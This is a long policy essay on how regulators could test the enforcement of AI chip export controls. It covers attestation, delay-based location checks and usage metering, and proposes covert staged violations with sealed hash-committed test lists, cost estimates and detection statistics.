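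A customer can break the rental limit without moving a chip or running unapproved software, so neither location verification nor attestation would reveal it. The evidence should be in contracts, bills and ownership records. Suppose one customer rents 500 H100s in a data centre and another rents 400 in a linked one. Each is below the limit, but if both belong to the same Chinese parent, their combined total of about 14.4 million units exceeds it. The rule requires data centres and exporters to check for a common owner, so if BIS ever staged such a case, it would be testing them too. GAO's tests with invented companies suggest that examiners often accept ownership papers because they are complete.

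### A bill without staged tests

The Chip Security Act would require a mechanism on exported chips that can reveal whether they have gone somewhere forbidden. Congressman Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June, is a detailed version. It would give the Commerce Department a year from the law's passage to require such a mechanism on exported AI chips meant for data centres. The text accepts on-site audits, location checks that time a chip's replies, and "periodic attestations" by a trustworthy company that all its chips are accounted for. These attestations are a company's written assurances, which are much weaker than a statement signed by the chip.

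The amendment would require the department to assess how easily someone could tamper with or disable the methods it examines, and to estimate what doing so on a large scale would cost. The department would have to do this within two years, and then once a year for three more years. But the amendment does not mention staged violations, covert or declared, or require an estimate of how often the whole arrangement would detect a breach.

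The cost of tampering does not determine by itself whether smuggling pays. Suppose that a smuggler gains $20,000 from each diverted chip that goes unnoticed, loses $30,000 on each one that the authorities catch, and spends $5,000 per chip on defeating the mechanism. With a detection probability of *d*, his average profit is

20,000(1 − *d*) − 30,000*d* − 5,000 = 15,000 − 50,000*d*.

Smuggling is profitable as long as *d* is below 30 per cent. The proposed assessment would provide the $5,000 figure, but the department would also need an estimate of *d* to tell whether smuggling is still profitable.

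Under another provision, the department could verify the location and ownership of exported chips in any manner it considers appropriate. That might be broad enough to permit staged cases, although the text doesn't explicitly permit them. A further provision would let the department require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. If the department chooses not to require this, people outside the company that received a failed check may never learn of it.

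Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers circulated new versions of the bill in November, hoping to add it to the annual defence bill. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. The wording could therefore still change, and Congress had not finished its work when Huang testified.

### Attestation

Attestation is the most mature of the three mechanisms because customers can already use it on chips they have bought. Once a day or on request, Nvidia's verification service compares the chip's signed measurements of its firmware and settings with reference values that Nvidia produced with the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Attestation through Fleet Intelligence works on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, can report how busy they are but can't attest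 this way.

A chip with altered firmware should leave a failed check in the records. An honest owner who falls behind on updates might also get one, since Nvidia says the check confirms that a configuration is up to date as well as untampered with. The customer sees the result on its own dashboard. For a regulator, detection should mean that somebody outside the customer's company learns of the failure, rules out a missed update and demands an explanation. The check and the dashboard exist today, but Nvidia has not said who, if anyone, takes those further steps between audits.

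A regulator could have someone else check the signed measurements instead of relying on Nvidia's verdict. Intel offers a service that does this, but it still gets the reference values and the status of the chips' certificates from Nvidia. If that data contained a mistake, Intel's and Nvidia's services could both pass the same bad chip.

Neither Nvidia nor BIS appears to have published how often attestation, or any other check on chips in use, catches a violation or raises a false alarm. The few existing figures come from laboratory tests and simulations.

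### Recognising a chip without its key

Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key. The verifier could then no longer tell which device had produced a valid signature, and its records would show nothing wrong.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead. If the fingerprint of the responding device doesn't match the one on file, the verifier knows something has changed, even though the signature is valid. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

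"Up to" means that this was the best result, and a small test can't show that the method would work on a large fleet. If a test recognises all of 50 chips, the method for a clean record gives an upper limit of 5.8 per cent on the error rate. At that rate, a verifier that checked 100,000 chips every day would have 5,800 false alarms a day. Bringing the limit down to 0.1 per cent, which would still allow 100 false alarms a day, would require a test of about 3,000 chips with no errors. The researchers would also have to find out whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, heats up or receives new software.

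Fingerprinting is a promising way to address a specific weakness, but no deployed system is known to use it. A regulator could not yet include it in a routine test, though the regulator could lend the researchers a larger and more varied set of chips.

### Location verification

CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips* compared five ways to find out where a chip is: visits, mailing chips to an inspector, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Feldgoise and his co-authors asked whether each method was accurate, secure, and repeatable, and whether outsiders could verify its results. Only visits and timed replies ("ping-based verification") met all four conditions. By this standard, a Fleet Intelligence inventory with zones that the customer fills in would not be enough by itself.

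Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare costs. In every scenario, timed replies found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as visits did. This strongly supports timed replies if the simulations cover the realistic cases, but a model generated the detections. Staged cases could supply measured detection probabilities to use instead.

The method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET figure that Voltgrid News takes from Tech Times. Central Singapore is about 25 km from Johor Bahru in Malaysia, so a timed reply might not show which side of that border a chip is on. But the method is accurate enough to detect diversion to China, which worries Congress most. Guangzhou is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal in glass fibre would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip, compared with less than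 one for a chip in the same city as the server.

A chip that had moved to Guangzhou would therefore always answer a server in Singapore slowly, while one that had stayed would do so only when the network was busy. If congestion delays one reply in five by 26 milliseconds or more, ten slow replies in a row would happen by chance in about one in ten million series of ten challenges. This assumes that the delays are independent, but a damaged cable could slow every reply for a week, so the verifier should spread its challenges over several days and check whether neighbouring chips have slowed down too.

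Whoever runs the servers would see this pattern first. Detection would again depend on an analyst, either at the server operator or at BIS, following it up. Staff may be the scarcest part of this arrangement, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls BIS's resources extremely constrained.

The technology doesn't seem to be the obstacle. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia agrees that it can verify location with software. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several verification methods that governments could introduce in about a year. But until Nvidia explains how it checks location, outsiders can't tell whether a test would run against a measured location or one that the customer entered.

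### The chip that does not answer

The hardest case is a chip that stops replying altogether, because the analyst doesn't have even a slow reply to interpret. The verifier's records look the same whether the chip is in a storeroom, has broken, is on a network with no outside connection, as in some sensitive data centres, or has been taken to China and disconnected.

In an example with made-up figures, a verifier tracks 100,000 chips. On a given day, 2 per cent of them, or 2,000, are silent for innocent reasons, such as being in storage or in a broken server, and another 100 are silent because smugglers have taken them. Only about one silent chip in 21 has been diverted, so most inspections of silent chips would find no smuggling.

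The verifier can wait before investigating. If nine in ten of the innocent chips are back within 30 days, 200 remain on the list alongside the 100 diverted ones. A one-in-three chance of diversion is worth a serious investigation, but by then the smugglers have had a month's head start. Huizenga's amendment would leave this choice to the Commerce Department, which would decide how much time is reasonable for repairs. A 90-day period would spare honest owners a lot of paperwork, but it would also give a smuggler three months before anyone had to report the missing chip.

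The timing helps somewhat in telling smuggled chips from broken ones. Chips usually break one at a time, while smugglers take whole servers or racks, so 64 chips that go silent in the same hour deserve more attention than 64 that go silent over a year. But a power cut or an owner shutting down an old room also silences a whole rack at once.

Enforcement ultimately depends on in-person inspections, and inspectors can be fooled. Earlier in 2026, US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Tom's Hardware reports that the alleged scheme used false paperwork and dummy server shells, and that the real machines left after the inspections. An inspector who only counted boxes would have found the right number. A better check is for the inspector to watch as each chip is switched on and signs a fresh challenge.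 This is enough to verify a stored chip, but a broken chip can't sign anything, so the inspector has to identify it from its parts and repair records.

Even a careful count is valid only for the day of the visit. Before the hearing, Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips held by Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for smuggling. In December he told senators that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled any chips and had found no proof. He also said Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after it blocked some inspections. A blocked inspection is as ambiguous as a silent chip, and Nvidia acted on it without waiting for proof. A regulator could likewise respond to long silences by stopping further sales to an owner until he accounts for the missing chips.

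Some chips are never enrolled, so the verifier won't see them stop reporting. To notice these chips, it needs a list of every chip sold and its current owner. IAPS recommended such a central register for use with location checks, and Huizenga's amendment would allow the Commerce Department to keep one. Nvidia's sales records may not be enough, because a chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

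When a diverted chip stops reporting, the verifier has caught it only if someone establishes, within a fixed time, that the chip is neither in storage nor broken. This is the most widely available of the tests a regulator might run at the end of 2026, because even a Hopper chip that can't attest can stop reporting. The test needs only an owner willing to let some chips stop reporting.

### Metering

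Metering is the least mature mechanism because meters on the chip still need research, as Ansari noted. The nearest substitute in use is Fleet Intelligence's record of how busy each chip is and how much power it draws. A program on the customer's own server collects these readings. Nvidia describes signatures on the integrity measurements but not on these readings.

An undeclared training job should leave a mismatch between two records. The chip readings might show heavy use in a month when the owner declared little work, or the building's electricity bill might be too high for the readings. The customer sees the readings first, and an auditor can see the mismatch only if she also has the declaration or the bill. That second record is starting to become available in some places. In November Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power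 use, according to The Vanguard USA. The violation would count as detected if someone compared the two records and asked the owner to explain the difference.

There is currently little for a meter to enforce. The remote-access rule limits how much computing power a customer can rent, whether or not they use it, so a regulator can enforce the limit by checking contracts, without counting operations. A test of metering in 2026 could show whether an auditor notices that two records don't match, but not whether the chip counted correctly.

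Researchers have also found that a finished AI model can carry evidence of the type of chip used to train it. Training starts from random numbers, and the software splits the work of generating them among the chip's processor cores. The pattern in these numbers depends on the number of cores, which is 132 on a Hopper chip and 148 or 152 on a Blackwell. Traces of the pattern survive in the trained model. In Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*, the research group Unemployment Labs reports that six models from four Chinese companies carry the pattern of Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not export to China.

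The group checked its method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. The error rate could still be as high as 12 per cent, and none of those developers had tried to hide anything. The method works only on models whose weights anyone can download. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out that it also doesn't show where the chips were, and that the companies may have rented them abroad legally. Still, the owner of the chips doesn't have to install or report anything, so a regulator could use the method to find cases that its other checks should have caught.

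## How a regulator could stage evasion on governed chips

A regulator could stage evasion of chip safeguards already in service to learn whether anyone would notice a diverted chip. A limited search in early December 2026 found no published proposal for such a test, although one may exist. The nearest proposals mostly deal with examining chips before they go on sale. For example, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that BIS certify the security of some chips as a condition of export. Certification gives little evidence of whether an analyst will read a chip's alarm two years later.

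*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes exercises in which government experts attack leading AI companies. It bases them on a 1997 exercise in which a US National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks. But the proposed exercises would test whether someone could secretly corrupt an AI model, and some would run on replicas instead of live systems.

The closest thing to a planted violation on a chip is in Kimpson's (2026) *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and fitted a model to the current the chip drew during its declared work, which was idling or answering users' requests. The model flagged anything that looked different, and it caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among the declared work. He then left some kinds of declared work out of part of the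 recordings used to build the model. The altered model missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so nobody watching it would have seen a problem.

Kimpson exposed the fault by giving both monitors work he knew was training. The working monitor flagged all of it, and the failed one flagged 0.17 per cent. He recommends that verifiers run such controls, but warns that a control that is easy to detect can mislead. With a different fault, the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training but missed the hidden run that most resembled declared work. A control therefore has to be as well disguised as the cheating it represents.

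The regulator would have to borrow the rest of her programme from other fields: cover customers from GAO's undercover purchases, a control team from European bank tests, and a steady flow of disguised cases from forensic laboratories. Nobody is known to have tried this combination on chips. The deadlines and most of the prices below are assumptions for a first plan.

### Buying the chips and enrolling them

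The regulator should buy her chips from ordinary resellers, in several countries and over several months. If she asked the chip maker for them, the maker would have a list of serial numbers to watch.

The buyers are cover customers, companies that exist only for the test, and they should resemble the companies and institutions that real smugglers use. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, has traced restricted chips to China through university purchases and through companies in Southeast Asia that ship goods onwards. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia, and that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The regulator might therefore set up a small cloud company, a distributor and, with a university's consent, a research laboratory. Some of these customers should look ordinary,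 because if they all looked suspicious, a high catch rate might only mean that analysts are wary of new distributors in Malaysia.

Each customer installs the reporting software, registers an address and obeys the rules for at least a month. This gives the verifier a normal history to compare with the breach. The month also avoids an unfair test, because location checks based on delay reveal little while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar notes.

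A reseller may refuse to sell to a cover customer, or BIS may refuse it a licence. The regulator should record each refusal as a success for the customer checks and leave it out of the detection rate for chips in use.

### Six kinds of breach

The regulator defines each breach by what the verifier's records should show. Before the first probe, she also writes down how soon a person must respond and what would make her stop early.

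| Breach | Expected alarm in the records | Human response due within | Stop early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place | Replies too slow for the registered address on several days | 7 days | The regulator loses track of the chip |
| Silence | No replies from a chip that used to answer | 30 days for one chip, 7 for a whole server | Police are about to search the site |
| Unapproved software | A fingerprint that matches no approved version | 3 days | The software turns up on a machine outside the test |
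| One identity twice | Valid answers under one identity that a single chip could not have given | 3 days | The verifier is about to block a real customer's chips |
| Usage mismatch | A usage record that disagrees with a workload of known size | 30 days after the monthly report | Other customers of the data centre lose service |
| Cluster above its licence | More chips, or more rented computing power, than the licence allows | 30 days | BIS is about to penalise the data centre |

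The deadlines are short because diversion can be quick. US prosecutors allege that smugglers diverted about $510 million worth of servers to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegation, but if it is accurate, a verifier with 90 days to react could have opened its first case after the last server had gone. The deadline is longer when a single chip goes silent because most silent chips have innocent explanations.

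A response counts only if someone outside the customer's company opens a case and asks the owner to explain. The cover customer then gives a plausible excuse, such as that the chip is in storage. The verifier should ask for proof, such as a fresh signed reply. An analyst who accepts the excuse without proof makes the same mistake as the border inspectors who accepted GAO's forged licence. The regulator records the result of each step.

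For a wrong-place probe, the chip has to be far enough from its registered address for the verifier to detect the move. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives the median accuracy of location by delay as about 60 miles (97 km), so half of all estimates are further off than that. If the analysts missed a 50 km move, that would be little evidence about how well they do their job. A move of several hundred kilometres between two permitted countries is a fair test. The chip doesn't have to go to China, because in either case the verifier would see replies that are too slow for the registered address. The regulator should first confirm that the verifier's rule covers any chip that has left its registered address. If the rule covers only forbidden countries, the verifier would be right to ignore the move.

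The usage probe needs a workload whose size the regulator has already measured on her own machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a verifier may have to check how much computation a declared job uses, as well as what the job does. In line with Kimpson's advice, the regulator should make some of the mismatches between declared and actual computation small enough to pass for ordinary work.

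Staging unapproved software or a duplicate identity on a real chip could require techniques that would also help a smuggler. If so, the regulator can instead have a test record inserted into the verifier's incoming data, much as airports insert pictures of bombs into X-ray images. This tests whether the software flags the record and how the analyst handles it, but not whether a chip would produce such a record during an actual violation, so the regulator should report these results separately from those of tests on real chips.

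The licence probe has a small and a large version. In the small version, a cover customer with a licence for four chips installs a fifth. The large version tests the limit on rented computing power, which is about 750 H100 chips. Two cover customers with the same parent company on paper rent a total of 800 chips for a day, and the regulator checks whether anyone adds the two contracts together.

The expected alarm would change if chips needed licences to run. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) has described a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and Congressman Bill Foster plans to propose mandatory operating licences in 2027. The probe would then test whether a chip without a valid licence stops working, as it should.

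### Ordinary chips as controls

To measure false alarms, the regulator also needs chips that she knows are following the rules.

A false-alarm rate that looks low for one chip can be far too high for a fleet. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour. His recordings were too short to establish the true rate. He had less than half an hour of test recordings for user requests, and although the monitor raised no alarms in that time, the true rate could still be as high as six an hour.

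Each planted chip can serve as a control until its breach begins. If the regulator spreads 354 breaches evenly over a year, the chips spend an average of half a year each as controls, or 177 chip-years in total. Adding 146 chips that never break a rule would bring the total to 500 chips and 323 chip-years of controls. If none of these chips raised a false alarm while serving as a control, the upper limit on the false alarm rate would be about 0.9 per cent a year. A fleet of 100,000 chips could then produce up to about 930 false alarms a year, which a team of analysts could investigate.

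Some of the controls should look suspicious for an honest reason. One owner might be a version behind on updates, another might have sent a chip for repair and kept the papers, and a third might have exactly as many chips as its licence allows. The verifier should ask about each case, see the evidence and close it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, wants rival states to run a similar exercise before they rely on a verification system. They would test the system to learn what typically causes false alarms, and agree on an investigation procedure that reliably ends in a finding of technical error or malice.

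### The sealed list

If real smugglers take chips from a customer that the regulator approved, an embarrassed official could claim that the case was a planted test. The official could also omit from the results any test that nobody caught. Sealing a list of the tests beforehand prevents both.

Before the year begins, the regulator writes an entry for each chip she controls, giving the serial number, the kind of breach or the word "control", the planned week, the expected alarm and the deadline. She runs each entry through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces one of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the fingerprint, or to find a second text with the same fingerprint. She publishes the fingerprints and keeps the entries secret, a procedure cryptographers call a commitment.

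Each entry also needs a long random number, or a curious analyst could guess the entries. With 100,000 chips, six kinds of breach and 52 weeks, there are only about 31 million combinations, and a laptop could try them all within minutes if the rest of the wording is predictable.

At the end of the year, the regulator publishes the entries and their random numbers. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with the ones published earlier. If the regulator had changed even one digit of a serial number, the fingerprint would no longer match. Any breach that does not match an entry's chip, kind and week was real rather than planted.

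The regulator could still abuse the list by entering thousands of chips as planned tests and later revealing only the entries that suit her, so she has to reveal all of them, including cancelled tests. A corrupt official could also enter a friend's chip to pass off the friend's real violation as a test. An outside auditor should therefore check that the regulator bought each listed chip, and that someone staged each test or recorded its cancellation on the day.

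Each entry has its own fingerprint, so the regulator can open one early without exposing the others, for example if police arrest the manager of a cover company. To hide how many tests she has planned, she can publish 1,000 fingerprints, 500 of them for blank entries. When she opens the year's entries, she exposes that year's cover companies, so she closes them, sells the chips and sets up new companies.

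Cankaya's system uses the same tool in the other direction. The data centre's owner commits to records of its work, and the verifier later picks some at random to be examined in a secure environment.

### When one probe is enough

With 59 catches and no misses in a class, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate for that class is below 5 per cent. Six classes therefore need

6 × 59 = 354 chips,

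or about 0.35 per cent of a fleet of 100,000. That is roughly how many chips Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence software covers. TecnoAndroid points out that this number does not show how well the software works against diversion, and the 354 probes could begin to fill that gap.

The confidence level applies to each class separately. If the verifier missed 5 per cent of breaches in all six classes, at least one class would still produce a clean record about one time in four. To be 95 per cent sure of all six limits at once, the regulator needs 93 probes per class, or 558 chips in total.

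The count also assumes that each chip can be used on its own to stage a violation. This is realistic for single cards like the one Kimpson tested, but many data-centre chips come eight to a server, and eight chips that move together count as only one probe. If every probe took a whole server, the programme would need 2,832 chips.

One probe is enough to test a step that software performs identically on every chip, until somebody changes the software. Comparing a chip's fingerprint with the approved list is probably such a step. After each firmware release, the regulator can present one unapproved version on each generation of chip and see whether the flag appears. She can do this openly and reuse the same chips, because announcing a test doesn't by itself change how the software runs. She should still keep the chips' serial numbers from the maker, whose engineers could write software that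 treats those chips differently. A short monthly repeat would show whether someone has muted the alert since the last release.

She needs 59 probes for each class of violation whose outcome depends on a person's judgement or varies from site to site. Slow replies, silent chips, usage mismatches and licence breaches depend on an analyst. Unapproved software and duplicate identities may not need one if the system automatically opens a case and suspends further sales to the owner. The regulator could then test those two classes openly after each release, and the other four would need only 4 × 59 = 236 covert probes.

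Huizenga's proposed amendment would allow different safeguards in different regions and for different companies. If Malaysia relied on timed replies and Brazil on visits by auditors, those would be two separate detectors, and 59 catches in Malaysia would not show how well the audits in Brazil work.

Frequent probes can also lead analysts to expect tests. Among thousands of silent chips, 59 planted ones a year would not stand out. But if real duplicate identities turned up only twice a year, 59 planted ones would make up 97 per cent of the total, and an analyst could reasonably assume that any duplicate was a test. The verifier should therefore forbid analysts to close a case on that assumption. For very rare alarms, the regulator may also prefer a dozen probes a year and a weaker limit of 22 per cent.

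### What it would cost

The price of a chip is the largest uncertainty. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each. The budget below uses $45,000 per chip, and all its other prices are assumptions.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 500 chips at $45,000, resold after a year at half price | $11.25 million |
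| Space, servers and power at $5,000 per chip | $2.5 million |
| 100 cover companies at $20,000 | $2 million |
| 20 staff at $200,000 | $4 million |
| Outside laboratory and auditor | $2 million |
| Shipping and travel | $1 million |
| Six one-day rentals of 800 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour | $0.3 million |
| Total | about $23 million |

In the first year the regulator would need a further $11 million in cash to pay for the chips before reselling any. The total comes to about $65,000 per covert probe, compared with about $270 per staged case at Houston's forensic laboratory.

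The $23 million is about 5 per cent of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for the whole of BIS in fiscal year 2027. Avellar cites that request and notes that even this would not close the agency's resource gap. The $23 million is also about 0.5 per cent of the value of a fleet of 100,000 chips. Cankaya thinks verification hardware should cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, so yearly testing on this scale would add noticeably to the cost of verification.

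The programme could easily cost more than some of the safeguards it tests. IAPS estimated that software-based location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a larger IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each.

A pilot would be much cheaper. The regulator could test only whether enforcement detects chips that are in the wrong place or go silent, using 118 chips that cooperating owners already have. Paying the owners $1,000 per chip for lost use, spending $3,000 on each of the 59 moves and employing four people would cost about $1.1 million. The pilot would not test the checks on new customers. The owners would also know about the tests and might warn the chip maker, because they depend on it for their next delivery.

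Even a pilot of fifty-nine staged moves would give both sides a number to argue about in a dispute that has so far rested on assertions. The US chip industry's trade association called the proposed location requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment.

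### Who plants, who knows and who repairs

Nvidia sells the chips and runs the service that reports on them. It could lose a customer and embarrass its sales staff with every diversion it detects. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, says that companies would control the whole verification process and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. This may reassure companies that fear surveillance, but the government would not hear about an alarm that a company had wrongly dismissed.

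A small unit at the regulator, not the chip maker, should therefore choose and plant the probes. It should keep the list secret from the regulator's own licensing officers and analysts. The control team would consist of that unit, a lawyer, the outside auditor and one contact in each host government.

Someone at the chip maker has to be able to prevent a test from causing harm without knowing which cases are planted. A standing rule could require a senior person to call the control team before the company cuts off any customer for suspected diversion or makes a suspicion public. The rule covers both real and planted cases, so it doesn't reveal in advance which are planted. By the time of the call, the regulator has already measured most of the response.

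The regulator's choice of contact at Nvidia matters. Nvidia is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board. The head of security and a new head of national security will also report to Huang. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that this concentration of power could raise governance concerns. In November the board also set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. A committee member who does not work for Huang would be a better contact than one of his managers.

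The data centre's operator usually doesn't need to know about the test, because the cover customer rents space like any other customer. In the licence probe, the operator is part of the detection system being tested, because the new rule requires it to check who owns its customers.

The chip maker corrects its own software, the operator its customer checks, and BIS its handling of alarms. Some misses will have no technical cause. For example, if Nvidia does not receive a customer's location data, an alarm that a chip is in the wrong place might reach only the cover customer who caused it. A rule requiring that the alarm also go to someone else would fix this. For every miss, a named person should propose a repair by a fixed date, and the regulator should stage the same breach again before closing the case.

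BIS would also be testing itself, and the American airports showed how easy an agency can make its own tests. An outside body, such as GAO or the Commerce Department's inspector general, could run 10 of the 59 probes in each class with its own cover companies. Suppose the detector caught 47 of BIS's 49 probes but only 5 of the outsiders' 10. If both sets were equally hard to catch, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, so either the outsiders had staged harder cases or news of BIS's tests was leaking.

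Avellar also raises the possibility of independent auditors whom BIS would accredit to verify chips, though no accreditation system exists yet. These auditors could eventually plant probes too, as long as the companies they test do not choose or pay them.

### Law, customs and foreign hosts

Huizenga's amendment includes a general power to verify chips that might cover staged breaches, but it would also make any breach of its provisions a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, the main US law on exports of sensitive technology. A staged breach could then technically be an offence by the cover company, and perhaps by a reseller who knew nothing about the test. It would be safer for the bill to expressly permit staged breaches and protect people who take part unknowingly than to rely on the general power. Until Congress passes such a provision, the regulator would need a legal opinion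 and written authority for each kind of breach.

*Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) considers location checks under the same act and under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The second law is a good reason for the regulator to stage breaches only on chips it owns or has permission to use, and to leave the data centre's and the verifier's systems alone. To place a test record in the verifier's data, the regulator needs consent from someone with authority there.

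The amendment's requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so the regulator could rehearse at home but would have to run the real tests abroad. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS's new rule requires licences, with some exceptions, for advanced chips sent to the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and the other likely transit points. The cover companies should apply for these licences in the ordinary way, because if the control team arranged the approvals, the test would skip the customer check, and every licensing officer the team spoke to could leak the test.

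Customs declarations should state the goods and their value truthfully, so that the invented buyer is the only deception. Chips are harmless to handle, unlike the radioactive material in GAO's tests, and the more likely problems are theft and a diplomatic dispute. If a planted chip disappears, the regulator must immediately treat the loss as a real diversion.

An American agency that set up cover companies in Malaysia without permission could break Malaysian law and turn its government against the controls. The agency should obtain consent first, as GAO did when it arranged for foreign police to receive its dummy military parts. Malaysian officials may also have useful records, such as the power use that data centres there will have to disclose, which they could compare with the usage a cover company reports.

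In some countries, privacy laws or laws that keep data within the country may prevent usage records from reaching an American verifier. Huizenga's amendment requires the Commerce Department to explain how its rules would apply there. A local verifier could examine the records and pass on only the alarm, but the probes would then have to test that verifier too.

Governments that agree to host tests probably also cooperate most readily in real investigations. A high detection rate in Singapore would therefore be weak evidence about a country that refused to host tests. The regulator can publish results by country and inspect more often in countries where she has no results.

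## What a passed test cannot show, and other objections to staged cheating

Suppose the regulator runs her programme for a year and the verifier catches all 236 covert probes. A sceptic could accept the result and still doubt that the verifier would catch a determined state, because the regulator can stage only evasions she knows about. A state with a lot to gain might develop and use a method that nobody else knows, in which case her tests would have left out the cheating that matters most.

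The sceptic's arithmetic is right. Say that small smugglers divert 100 chips that year by methods the regulator has tested, and the verifier catches them all. A foreign intelligence service diverts 10,000 more by a secret method that leaves the verifier's records looking normal, and the verifier catches none. Error seeding divides the 100 chips caught by the detection probability the regulator measured, which was 100 per cent, and so gives her an estimate of 100 diverted chips. The true total is 10,100, of which the verifier caught about 1 per cent. More probes of the kinds she already stages would not correct the estimate, because none of them tests the secret method.

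A chemistry test in the winter of 2024–25 shows how much a score can depend on what the testers include. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, tests laboratories with samples to which another laboratory has added chemicals relevant to the treaty. The published results cover 23 laboratories and eight added chemicals (OPCW, 2025). All 23 laboratories reported ethyl methylphosphonic acid, but only seven reported the substance listed as chemical G. Five laboratories missed only G, so if the testers had left it out, those five would have had perfect scores and no reason to check for weaknesses.

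The probes are still worth running because they show that the known routes remain closed. A state that wants to cheat then has to develop a new method, which takes time and money and involves people who may talk. If somebody had switched off the alarm for slow replies, the state could move the chips without a secret method.

Probes also show whether analysts follow up odd records, which matters for catching secret methods too. Suppose a secret method leaves an odd trace in the records one time in five. Analysts who follow up 90 per cent of odd records have an 18 per cent chance of catching it, compared with 2 per cent if they follow up only 10 per cent. The regulator can measure and improve the follow-up by planting breaches she already understands, because analysts start with much the same questions whatever caused the odd record.

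When a method of cheating leaves no trace, even good analysts can't detect it, and the regulator needs evidence from sources other than the detector, such as informants. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue more generally in *Verification for International AI Governance* that every verification tool is imperfect, so states often have to combine several.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which prepares to verify a treaty that is not yet in force, already works this way. Its head, Robert Floyd, discussed the limits of its sensors in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a November 2026 interview with Elena Chernenko for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The sensors can detect a nuclear explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere in the world, but the treaty also bans smaller ones. Floyd expects the sensors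 to improve but never to detect explosions with a yield near zero. For those he relies on consultations between governments, confidence-building measures and inspections on the ground. Floyd knows which explosions his sensors miss, but a chip regulator doesn't know which evasions her probes miss, so she should also pay researchers to look for new evasions and add each one they find to her probes.

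### A pass rate as a target

Publishing the pass rate could make the public too confident and the regulator's staff worse at their jobs. Politicians and journalists may read the rate as the chance that any cheat will be caught, and officials whose budgets depend on it have a reason to raise it by whatever means is easiest.

A single passed test can make people overconfident. In 2014 the CTBTO staged a mock nuclear test in Jordan, and its inspectors found the evidence. According to IPS's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014), Lassina Zerbo, then the organisation's head, said the exercise had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us". But one catch in one try is compatible with a miss rate as high as 95 per cent. John Walker, who led the evaluation, was more careful, calling the exercise successful "on its own terms" in CTBTO's *Largest-ever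 CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*.

Tests that cover only some kinds of breach can draw staff away from the rest. Suppose a verifier catches 80 per cent of the kinds of breach that the regulator tests and 40 per cent of all other kinds. To raise the score, its managers move analysts from the untested kinds to the tested ones, and the rates change to 95 and 20 per cent. If half of all real breaches are of the tested kinds, the overall detection rate falls from 60 to 57.5 per cent while the published rate rises by 15 points. The overall rate will fall further if smugglers work out which kinds the regulator tests and switch to the others.

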